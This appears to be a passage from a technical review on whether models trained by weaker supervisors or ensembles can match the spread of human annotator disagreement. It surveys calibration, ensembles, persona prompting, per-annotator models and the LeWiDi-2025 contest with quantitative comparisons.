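### Calibrating afterwards without true labels

Another option is to let the student correct its supervisors and then repair the student's probabilities. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this repair using a weaker model as a reference. Neither model needs further training. The method uses both models' predictions on unlabeled items and assumes the weaker model is calibrated.

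The method works by finding contradictions between the two models. In an example from the paper, the strong model predicts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, averaging 40%, while the reference model always predicts 50%. If the reference model is calibrated, the true average is 50%, so the strong model's predictions are too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which under the Brier score means raising the predictions to 20% and 80%. This always improves the strong model's expected score, whatever the true rates in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement is possible only when the two models' predictions contradict each other.

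Shifting the student's predictions so that their average matches the supervisors' mean could partly reverse the effect of the confidence loss. Suppose the supervisors' mean is 62% for a group of comments, and this matches people on average. After training with the confidence loss, the student predicts 81% for four-fifths of the comments and 31% for the rest, an average of 71%. The method would lower both predictions by nine points, to 72% and 22%. The average would then be right, and the predictions would still differ between the two sets of comments. If that difference reflects real differences in opinion, the result is better than predicting 62% for every comment.

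Like temperature scaling, the method only adjusts predictions that the student has already made, so it can improve reliability but not resolution.

Kong and colleagues tested it on three families of language models with 8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The strong models were chatbots, which tend to be overconfident, and the references were the same models before being trained to follow instructions. The chatbots' ECE fell by more than 40% on common benchmarks, while their accuracy stayed about the same. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the references were calibrated to the truth rather than to a spread of opinion.

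Before applying the method to human disagreement, someone would need human votes to show that the reference matches people on average. A version of the theory covers slightly miscalibrated references, with a weaker guarantee. But if the supervisors and the student both predict 62% where 80% of people would say "abusive", their predictions agree, so the method doesn't correct the error.

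## Do groups of models disagree where people disagree?

A student that copies its supervisors closely will match people only if the supervisors' average does, so it matters why the supervisors differ from one another. There are at least four possible sources:

- Each supervisor started training from a different random seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the examples.
- Different teams pretrained the supervisors, with different text and architectures.
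- The supervisors are one model with different instructions, such as "answer as a retired nurse". Researchers call these instructions personas.
- Each supervisor learned from the labels or writing of different people.

Only the last source bases its differences on data about how people differ. The others could still produce a similar spread, because sentences that are hard for people to interpret may also be hard for models.

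### Doubt within models and disagreement between them

Entropy can separate two ways for a group of models to be uncertain. The entropy of the ensemble mean, called the total uncertainty, splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members' own predictions + disagreement between members

The disagreement term is the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble mean, so it is zero when all the members predict the same thing. The following table shows three groups of five models that all average 60% yes:

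| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 60% | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Three at 90%, two at 15% | 0.971 | 0.525 | 0.446 |
| Three at 100%, two at 0% | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

Individual voters resemble the last row, because each person casts one vote and all the uncertainty comes from differences between people. A model in that group stands for one person, while a model in the first group stands for the whole population. If 60% of people say yes, all three groups are still equally well calibrated to human disagreement. The naive and Bayesian losses of Cui and colleagues depend only on the mean, so they would also train the same student from all three groups.

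Models therefore don't have to disagree with each other to represent human disagreement, but their average prediction has to be as uncertain about each item as people are divided on it.

### Random seeds

In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) tested whether models trained on single labels could predict the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item. They compared drawing a model at random from their ensemble to drawing a person from a population, with the random seed in place of personal experience. However, the models didn't differ in experience as people do, because they all started from the same pretrained network, RoBERTa-Large, and learned from the same labels.

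Zhou and colleagues compared this ensemble with three other methods. The first uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Dropout is normally used only during training, but Zhou and colleagues left it on and ran each item through one network several times, so each run acted as a slightly different model. The second is temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to the human shares on 100 items. The third, distribution distillation, relabels the whole training set with a teacher model's probabilities and then trains a new model on them.

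Here are the KL divergences from the human shares on the two natural language inference parts of the dataset (lower is better):

| Method | ChaosNLI-S | ChaosNLI-M |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, average of ten runs | 0.466 | 0.802 |
| Ensemble of different seeds | 0.421 | 0.732 |
| Dropout | 0.329 | 0.581 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Distillation from the temperature-scaled model | 0.180 | 0.188 |
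| Chance | 0.546 | 0.356 |
| Estimated human performance | 0.041 | 0.038 |

The ensemble reduced the KL divergence by only about a tenth. On ChaosNLI-M it remained far worse than the chance baseline, because KL divergence heavily penalizes predictions that give very low probability to an answer many people chose. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

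Temperature scaling reduced the divergence by 63% on one part and 77% on the other, although it adds no information about which items divide people. The main problem was therefore overconfidence, which the ensemble mostly had too. Temperature scaling with human label shares for only ten items lowered the divergence on ChaosNLI-M to 0.194. With majority labels for the 100 items instead, the divergence was 0.370.

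Making the members differ more doesn't necessarily help. When Zhou and colleagues chose the dropout rate using human shares, the extra noise softened the predictions. The divergence on ChaosNLI-M fell from 0.581 to 0.330, but accuracy on the majority label also fell, from 62% to 50%.

In one of their examples, the passage says that a professor began her career as a clerk for a federal judge, and the statement is that her career benefited from it. Of the people asked, 33% chose entailment, 66% neutral and 1% contradiction. Dropout predicted 16/84/0, which understates the share who chose entailment. Temperature scaling, which softens all predictions uniformly, predicted 31/59/10. That is closer for the two popular answers but gives 10% to contradiction, which almost nobody chose.

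Distillation is the method closest to weak-to-strong training, since one model learns from another's probabilities. The student matched people about as well as its teacher did, so it had learned the teacher's softened probabilities. But the teacher was the temperature-scaled model, not the ensemble, and the student was no larger than its teacher, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger student would reproduce an ensemble's disagreement.

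A study of handwritten digits gives better evidence about seeds. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel images from two datasets, with about six people per image. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image could show each digit from 0 to 9. They then trained small networks with six seeds and measured how much the probability of the correct label varied across seeds and over the last five passes through the data. The networks trained on human labels had mostly settled by then, so the remaining variation came mainly from the seeds.

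For one network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between this variation across seeds and the share of people who marked "unsure" was 0.61 after training on human soft labels and 0.46 after training on majority votes. The second figure is better evidence about seeds, because those networks never received the annotators' minority answers. A few images that Pavlovic and colleagues inspected suggest that networks with different seeds differed most on digits with two reasonable readings, and less where an annotator had made a mistake. These results are encouraging, but "unsure" measures each person's own doubt, and doubt about a badly written 7 is different from disagreement between people about what is rude.

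In the second dataset, soft labels from a model were a worse training target than even hard labels from people. Its creators had blended pairs of digits and used an existing classifier to give each image a distribution over labels. When people labelled the same images, their most popular label differed from the classifier's for about a third of them. On images where people's answers varied, a network trained on the classifier's labels had a KL divergence from the human shares of 1.61, compared with 0.91 for training on the majority vote and 0.48 for training on human soft labels. The classifier's uncertainty was about the wrong images or the wrong digits. These were small networks and simple pictures, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same for language.

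### Different pretraining

Models' mistakes are strongly correlated, even when the models come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%.

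Models with the same developer or architecture shared more mistakes. But accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike than those of inaccurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed, so a group of better supervisors may vary less in its mistakes.

However, random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Wrong options on a test are rarely equally tempting, so two people who both miss a question would also often choose the same option. Showing that models are less diverse than people requires comparing the two directly. Kim and colleagues cite one such comparison by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were.

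Kim and colleagues also studied a matter of judgment, how well a résumé fits a job. They had 20 models rate résumés and subtracted the researchers' own ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That is not strong evidence of a shared bias, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings creates a correlation by itself. If the ratings from two models and the human all varied by the same amount and were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.5.

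Adding models to a group helps less on factual questions when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models don't always agree this much on wrong answers. Across 160 questions that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got wrong, the share choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about chance level to 100%.

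Models may still disagree where people do when there is no single correct answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide the most favorable evidence in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took tasks from 14 political science studies, such as judging whether a text is about gun control or contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers labeled every text without discussing them, and 13 language models labeled the texts using the same written instructions.

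Disagreement among the models is measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. This is 0 when all the models agree, about 0.26 when they split 11 to 2, and about 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks where people agreed more reliably, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Disagreement among the models also helped identify texts that divided a separate group of 165 online workers.

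These models tended to disagree where people disagreed, but not always as much. In the more reliable tasks, two people gave different answers about 13% of the time, and the published averages imply roughly 12% for two models. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were about 25% for people and only 15% for models. A student trained on the models' average would learn to find the contested texts in those tasks but would probably underestimate how contested they are.

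The disagreement in these tasks also came largely from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people. Better instructions would do much less to settle differences in values. The three people were all doctoral students trained in political science, so they may not have differed much in background or values.

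Weak supervisors may also disagree simply because they can't do the task. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. Two of the smaller models did worse with the clearer but longer instructions. The results on correlated errors suggest that strong models may have the opposite problem and agree too much. Cui and colleagues' five supervisors, which shared about twice as many mistakes as independent models would, had some of both problems.

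*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) also found more uncertainty as agreement among three human annotators fell, but within the models' own answers. Models could choose one of two positions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say" when the person took a side. This is closer to five models that each give one position 60% than to five models split three to two. Such models could still give the right mean, but only if the training labels include their uncertainty as well as their top answers.

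### Personas, repeated samples and direct questions

Giving one model different personas is the obvious way to vary its answers, and it's easier than finding several models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, gave models the personas of different experts in a pilot for a project on tutoring transcripts. Agreement depended more on the model than on the persona, so they used models from several companies in the main study. A pilot on one task can't show that personas fail elsewhere, especially since experts applying the same written rules are supposed to agree. Personas with different values might disagree more on comments whose labels depend on those values.

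The main study again suggests that models often disagree because the rules are unclear. Six models labeled 6,595 utterances, and experts then labeled some of those on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons. A language model used these explanations to rewrite the rules. With the rewritten rules, the models' labels matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with rules that experts had revised over six months. If supervisors disagree because a rule is missing, adding the rule is better than training a student on the disagreement.

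Another option is to ask a model how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with sampling ten answers from the same model and counting them. They used three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Their 60 set-ups combined five model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and the two ways of getting a distribution.

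Asking for the share gave smaller errors than repeated sampling in 98% of matched comparisons on items with high disagreement, and in 93% on randomly chosen items. But the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. If 60 people in 100 would say yes, the correct answer is always "yes", so ten correct samples would put the share at 100%. The result is a good reason not to treat repeated samples as a group of people, but it doesn't test sampling with a different persona each time.

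Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared chat models trained on human feedback with reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They tested the chat models with and without chain of thought, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. On items with high disagreement, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons, while chain of thought improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped the reasoning models.

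The average errors are more mixed. When the prompts contained no examples, reasoning models were closer to the human shares than chat models answering directly on four of the five datasets, but chat models using chain of thought were closer than reasoning models on all five. On chatbot preferences, for example, the average error was 27 percentage points for direct answers, 24 for reasoning models and 20 for chain of thought. Chain of thought also involves reasoning, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, whereas the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. The tests used models from around the beginning of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

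All of these models were still too confident on contested items. The high-disagreement subset contained only items where the minority share was between a third and a half, so predicting 50% every time would give an error of at most 17 points. The average errors for every kind of reasoning were between 19 and 29 points. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the models didn't know that the researchers had selected contested items.)

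Two much smaller language models, fine-tuned on thousands of items with human shares, often did better. On random items from the hate speech dataset, the better of them had a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual variance in people's answers, against 0.46 for the best prompted model. On chatbot preferences, though, both fine-tuned models had correlations of almost zero, against 0.23 for the best prompted model. Their errors on the contested pairs were only 9 and 11 points, apparently because they had learned to predict something near 50% on most pairs without learning which pairs people disagree about.

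### Learning from different communities

The most direct way to build supervisors that differ as people do is to train each one on what different people wrote or chose. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, did this with communities. They fine-tuned six copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on news and social media from the left, center and right. When someone asks a survey question, the system produces a distribution of answers as follows:

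1. Each community model writes a comment on the question.
2. A separate model, usually a larger one, reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer.
3. The system averages these distributions, with weights that can reflect each community's share of the population.

Feng and colleagues compared the results with real survey answers from several countries, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. With all six community models, the distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316 for ChatGPT and from 0.329 to 0.274 for the base version of Llama-2-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions or human preferences. Using only the most suitable community model for each question was less accurate, with distances of 0.418 for ChatGPT and 0.295 for Llama-2-13B.

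Some of this improvement could come from the lower confidence that averaging produces, because the comparison didn't include a version of ChatGPT with all its probabilities softened by the same amount. But the gains also depended on whose writing the community models had learned from. They were largest for the United States, where much of the training text came from, and smallest for Nigeria. With the base Llama model, the distance from Nigerian answers even rose slightly, from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average and had little effect on other communities, a targeted improvement that softening alone would not explain.

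In another test, Feng and colleagues gave a model a persona based on a demographic attribute, such as a political party, and checked whether its top answer matched the most common answer in that group. ChatGPT matched 53.1% of the time with only the persona and 56.4% when it could also use a comment from a community model. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 44.8% and 50.8%. Adding the community model's comment therefore raised the match rate modestly, but the test did not account for the minority within each group.

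The evidence from moral dilemmas is weaker. The system also came closer to the targets there, but the researchers had set those to 50/50 for every ambiguous dilemma and 100/0 for every clear one, so the targets don't show how people would have divided.

*Modular Pluralism* is close to the idea of Cui and colleagues, since small models with different views inform a model that is usually larger, and the output is a distribution that can be compared with people's answers. The important difference is that it never trains the larger model, so the small models have to run every time someone asks a question. Without their comments, the larger model gives its old answers. The small models also don't label anything, since the larger model turns each comment into probabilities. When Feng and colleagues had the larger model summarize the comments instead, the summary reflected only about half of them,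 so some views can get lost even without training.

To turn this into weak-to-strong training, one could save the averaged distributions as soft labels, fine-tune the larger model on them, and test it on new questions without the community models. Comparing its answers with survey answers would show whether it had kept the spread of opinion. Community text doesn't record votes on particular items, though, and what a newspaper prints may differ from what its readers believe. Supervisors trained on individual annotators' labels would avoid that problem, but they need the human judgments that weak supervisors are supposed to replace.

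## How do supervisor ensembles compare with training on aggregated human judgments?

Anyone with enough human votes to build a supervisor for each annotator can also train the strong model directly on those votes, using either majority labels or vote shares. An ensemble is therefore worth building only if it adds something that the votes alone don't provide. In the ensemble approach, each supervisor learns how one annotator labels, all the supervisors label every item, and the strong model trains on the average of their labels.

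The studies below train models directly on human labels, and none uses a weaker model to teach a stronger student. They therefore show how much each source of labels reveals about disagreement, but not how much a strong student would learn from an ensemble. Cui and colleagues used weaker models to train a stronger student, but they had no human vote shares to compare it with.

### Vote shares against majority labels

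In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a clean comparison of the two simpler options on three datasets: ChaosNLI, with 100 votes per item; POPQUORN, where about seven people rated each text's politeness on five levels; and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, each labelled by about 50 people as one of ten kinds of object. They sampled the photographs to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement. People mostly agree about ordinary photographs, so the gains on those could be smaller.

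A large pretrained model turned each text or image into a list of numbers, and Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of it. They searched for the best training settings separately for majority labels and vote shares, then trained each version with ten random seeds. The average results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, vote shares | KL, majority labels | KL, vote shares | Change in entropy correlation |
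|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | +119% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | +24% |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | +40% |

Vote shares brought the predictions closer to human judgments on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The reductions in the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

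Some of this reduction may come from lower confidence on every item. The comparison can't rule this out because it didn't include a majority-label model with temperature scaling, and temperature scaling alone achieved a much larger reduction for Zhou and colleagues. The entropy correlation is better evidence that the classifier learned from vote shares which items divide people. It rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI, and softening every prediction by the same rule would be unlikely to more than double it.

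Still, 0.284 is a weak correlation. The KL divergence of 0.319 is not very good either, since a model that gave the three answers equal probability would score about 0.45. Zhou and colleagues' temperature-scaled RoBERTa reached 0.17 to 0.19 on the two parts of the same dataset. The two teams' test items differed, but the gap is large, so a better model may matter more here than a better training target.

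Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the annotation distribution is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. This is true of the shares in the whole population, but the shares in a small sample are still noisy estimates. If 60% of people find a text polite and seven people vote, the observed share will typically be off by about 19 percentage points. The classifier can still learn from these shares because the errors go in both directions and partly cancel out over many texts.

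The result agrees with Uma and colleagues' earlier finding that soft labels worked better than even gold labels, which a dataset's creators treat as correct. But when items had fewer or less careful judgments, using gold and soft labels together generally gave the best results on measures that assume one right answer.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range, with 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on the annotators' separate labels or on vote shares worked best across its metrics. If one model is trained on each person's vote as a separate example, its cross-entropy loss is the same as for vote shares, except that items with more votes count for more. The same algebra reduces the naive ensemble to its mean. Keeping the votes separate therefore makes little difference unless the model's input also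 identifies who cast them.

### One model per annotator

Knowing who voted can matter a lot when each item has only a few votes. Suppose 18 annotators share the work on a dataset, and six strict ones call any post with a certain insult hateful while the other 12 don't. The correct share of hateful votes for such a post is 33%. If three randomly chosen annotators label each post, 27% of these posts will get no strict annotators, and about 25% will get a strict majority. Nearly identical posts will therefore get opposite majority labels depending on who labeled them.

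*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives this problem as a reason to model annotators separately. Models that had learned which annotators are strict could predict all 18 answers for every post, including the 15 that nobody collected. A student trained on majority labels would learn about 25% for these posts, which is too low, but one trained on vote shares would learn the correct 33% if it saw enough similar posts for the sampling errors to cancel out. So separate models are most useful where similar items are rare.

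Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the idea on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had marked posts as hate speech or not, with about three people per post. They compared an ordinary classifier trained on majority votes with three ways of modeling the annotators, all based on the language model BERT:

- **Ensemble:** 18 separate models, each trained only on one person's labels.
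- **Multi-label:** one model with a single output layer that gives 18 answers, one for each person.
- **Multi-task:** one model with a shared body and a separate output layer for each person.

To predict the majority label, each of these methods took a vote among its 18 predicted answers. The scores were as follows:

| Method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
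|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst at predicting the majority, probably because each model learned from only one person's labels, and some people had labeled far fewer posts than others. It found 46% of the posts that the majority called hateful, compared with 69% for the ordinary classifier. The multi-task model also models each annotator separately, but everyone's labels train its shared layers. It beat the ensemble at both jobs and took about a seventh of the time.

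Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then checked whether the 18 predicted answers differed more on posts where people had disagreed. They measured disagreement, among both the predictions and the people, as the share of "yes" answers times the share of "no" answers. All three methods tracked human disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's probabilities or dropout did. The ensemble did slightly better than the other two.

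This is the most encouraging result for an ensemble of annotator models, but another test in the same study weakens it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a single BERT model to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with human disagreement, about the same as for the multi-task and multi-label models. Predicting which of these posts divide people therefore didn't seem to require modeling the people separately.

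Like entropy correlation, these correlations can't show whether the predicted shares were right. The measure is also crude because most posts had only three votes, which can only be unanimous or split two to one. And since the comparison included no classifier trained on vote shares, it doesn't show that annotator models do better than such a classifier.

The method also needs plenty of labels from each person. On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled for emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six supplied fewer than 100. Some had never marked an example of a given emotion, so the model could not learn when they would. The multi-task model had a higher F1 than the ordinary classifier on two of six emotions with all the annotators included, and on four of six without the 29 who supplied the fewest labels. The differences were mostly small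 compared with the variation between runs.

### A contest in predicting disagreement

More recent evidence comes from a 2025 contest in which teams competed to predict disagreement, described by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Teams could predict the vote shares on each item, each annotator's own label, or both. There were four datasets:

- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 replies, which four to six people each rated from 1 to 6.
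- **Irony:** 18,778 exchanges from social media in nine languages, with an average of about five yes/no votes each.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity in meaning.
- **Inference:** 500 natural language inference items, which the same four people labeled.

Fifteen teams entered. The top three overall each predicted individual annotators' labels, then combined them into vote shares. Opt-ICL further trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with disagreement, then on the contest data. Its prompt included as many of an annotator's past labels as would fit. DeMeVa gave a language model ten examples from each annotator, while twinhter trained a smaller BERT-based model on text-annotator pairs.

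The table below gives the distance between predicted and actual shares for these three systems and some others (lower is better). For sarcasm and paraphrase, the distance is how far probability would have to move along the rating scale to match the actual shares. For irony, it is the sum of the absolute differences for "yes" and "no", and inference uses a similar measure.

| System | What it predicts | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
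|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | Individual labels, then combined | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | Individual labels, then combined | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | Individual labels, then combined | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| PromotionGo | Shares only | – | 0.428 | – | – |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | Shares only | – | – | – | 0.308 |
| NLP-ResTeam | Shares and individual labels, separately | 1.393 | 0.551 | 3.136 | 1.000 |
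| Same shares for every item | – | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding annotators' behavior helps to predict the shares. It probably does, but less than the overall ranking suggests. A team that skipped a dataset was scored there as if it had guessed randomly, so teams that specialized could not place near the top. PromotionGo, which ignored who the annotators were, tied with Opt-ICL for first place on irony. It averaged several models trained on shuffled versions of the data, so it was also an ensemble, but its members didn't represent different people. Uncertain (Mis)Takes tied with twinhter for first place on inference by measuring how much a language model's explanations for different answers conflicted. NLP-ResTeam did model the annotators, but on three of the four datasets it did worse than predicting the same shares for every item.

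The best evidence for annotator models comes from the paraphrase and inference datasets, where the same four people labeled every item. *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* reports that its method works best in this kind of setting, with few annotators and a lot of information about each. The annotators also explained their labels, and all three leading systems used those explanations. Unlabeled items have no such explanations, so the systems' scores on these datasets may be a poor guide to how well they would label new items.

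Systems that modeled annotators had another advantage. To predict individual labels, they needed the identities of the people who had voted on each test item, so they could also combine the predictions for exactly those people. If the five voters on a post happened to be unusually strict, a good annotator model could predict a high share. That helps in the contest, but calibration to human disagreement concerns the whole population. A model that predicted the population's share perfectly would lose points on such a post.

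On irony, only Opt-ICL predicted individuals' labels significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. The error rate for twinhter was 31.9%, but its predicted shares were clearly better than giving every item the same shares. It must have learned something about which exchanges more people find ironic, even though it had trouble predicting which people would.

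*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tested both approaches. The team found that combining a language model's predictions for individual annotators gave competitive vote shares, and also saw promise in training RoBERTa models to predict the shares directly. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the team's fine-tuned RoBERTa did about as well on sarcasm as prompting the larger model. The approaches used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that shares are a worse target than individual labels.

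The contest's distance measure for irony also doesn't exactly reward calibration. Suppose 10% of people find a reply ironic and five of them vote. There is a 59% chance that nobody votes "ironic", so a model that predicts 0% will be off by 10 points on average, while one that predicts the true 10% will be off by about 12. Using absolute differences therefore rewards systems for leaving out small minorities, which the Brier score doesn't do. PromotionGo trained on the same kind of loss, so part of its success could come from this.

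### What an ensemble can add

Annotator models can label items no person has seen, but so can a single model trained on the annotators' vote shares. If people have voted on 3,000 comments and a website has a million, either approach could label the rest, and the single model would take less compute to train and run. The need to label new items is therefore not by itself a reason to train a separate model for each annotator.

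The case for annotator models is stronger when someone needs to know who holds which view. A moderator might want to know whether the people a comment offends mostly belong to one group, and vote shares don't show this. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues mention a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities under discussion gave different labels from graduate students. Such people are rare on ordinary crowd work platforms, so majority votes would nearly always overrule them, and vote shares would include their labels but give them very little weight.

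Separate models would also let researchers change how much weight each group gets. Suppose the models of younger annotators give a comment an average of 80% for "abusive" and those of older annotators give it 30%. If 70% of the annotators were younger, the overall share is 65%. Reweighted for a website where only 40% of users are younger, the share would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%, or 50%. The original votes could support the same calculation if each comment had many votes from both groups and the dataset recorded who cast them. With three votes per comment, some comments would have no votes from older annotators, but the models could estimate them.

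Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using their multi-task model this way to adapt one system to different value systems, but they don't test it. This use would depend on the annotators being typical of their groups. The contest results don't show whether it would work either, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

Reweighting is also limited in practice because it usually relies on demographics. A census or a user survey can show how many people are young, but not how many are strict about sarcasm. In the contest, the Opt-ICL team found that an annotator's past labels improved predictions a great deal, while demographics hardly helped. However, the McMaster team got better results from a RoBERTa model by adding demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. If people differ mostly within demographic groups, reweighting the groups will do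 little.

A student trained on the ensemble's average would not keep these benefits by itself. To match a different population later, someone would have to retrain the student or keep using the annotator models.

### When the votes are better

An ensemble's disagreement mixes real differences of opinion with the annotator models' mistakes. In the hate speech study, everyone who labeled the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44% of the multi-task model's 18 predicted answers did. Nobody called "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct" hateful, but 56% of the predicted answers did. Counting the predictions as votes would suggest that both posts divide people almost evenly. Only a few people labeled each post, and the examples come from posts where the study's two classifiers disagreed, so the errors are probably larger than usual.

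How many votes it takes to do better than an ensemble depends on the size of its errors. If a share s of the population would say yes, the share among n random voters has an expected squared error of s(1 − s)/n. An ensemble whose typical error is e has a squared error of e². The two are equal when

n = s(1 − s) / e²

If 60% of people find a comment abusive, an ensemble whose estimate of that share is typically off by 20 percentage points is as accurate as a sample of six human votes. One that is off by 10 points is as accurate as 24 votes, and one that is off by 5 points is as accurate as 96. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, 24 votes would cost about $1.20 per item. Even a fairly good ensemble is therefore a poor replacement for human votes on a few thousand important items, but it could save a lot of money on a million items.

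This calculation overstates the ensemble's value as a source of training labels because it considers one item at a time. When human votes and the ensemble have the same average error, the votes are better labels, because the errors in vote shares are random and a student that trains on many similar items can average them out. The errors of annotator models tend to follow patterns, such as missing hate speech that contains no slurs, and Burns and colleagues found that students remove random errors from their labels much more easily than systematic ones.

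The annotator models' information about these particular people also comes entirely from those people's votes. Pretraining can help the models learn from few votes, but a strong student has usually had more pretraining. If the student can train on the votes directly, the ensemble adds little except predictions of how known annotators would have voted on items they didn't label, and those predictions matter less as the number of votes per item grows.

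## How many supervisors are needed, and can a cheaper method replace them?

The number of human annotators needed depends on what the student should learn. Kohli tested this with DeBERTa, a small language model that had already learned natural language inference from single labels. Kohli trained it further on vote shares for 2,179 ChaosNLI items, calculated from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the votes on each item, then compared its predictions with all 100 votes on each of 467 other items. For each number of votes below 100, Kohli did 25 training runs, using five random seeds with each of five draws of votes.

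Training on majority labels gave a KL divergence of 0.232 and an entropy correlation of 0.482. Training on all 100 votes gave 0.135 and 0.652. The table shows how much of each improvement the smaller numbers of votes achieved, along with a second dataset, DICES-990, in which at least 58 people judged whether each of 990 items was safe or unsafe:

| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, KL gain | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation gain | DICES-990, KL gain | DICES-990, entropy correlation gain |
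|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

A few votes are therefore enough to get the probabilities roughly right, but learning which items divide people takes more votes. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the less popular answers, which three votes often miss completely.

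The student still did surprisingly well with three votes per item. The entropy of three votes on an item correlated only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, but the student trained on three votes per item reached 0.569 on items it had never seen. It apparently predicted disagreement better than three votes on the item itself did, probably because chance errors in the votes partly cancel out over thousands of training items.

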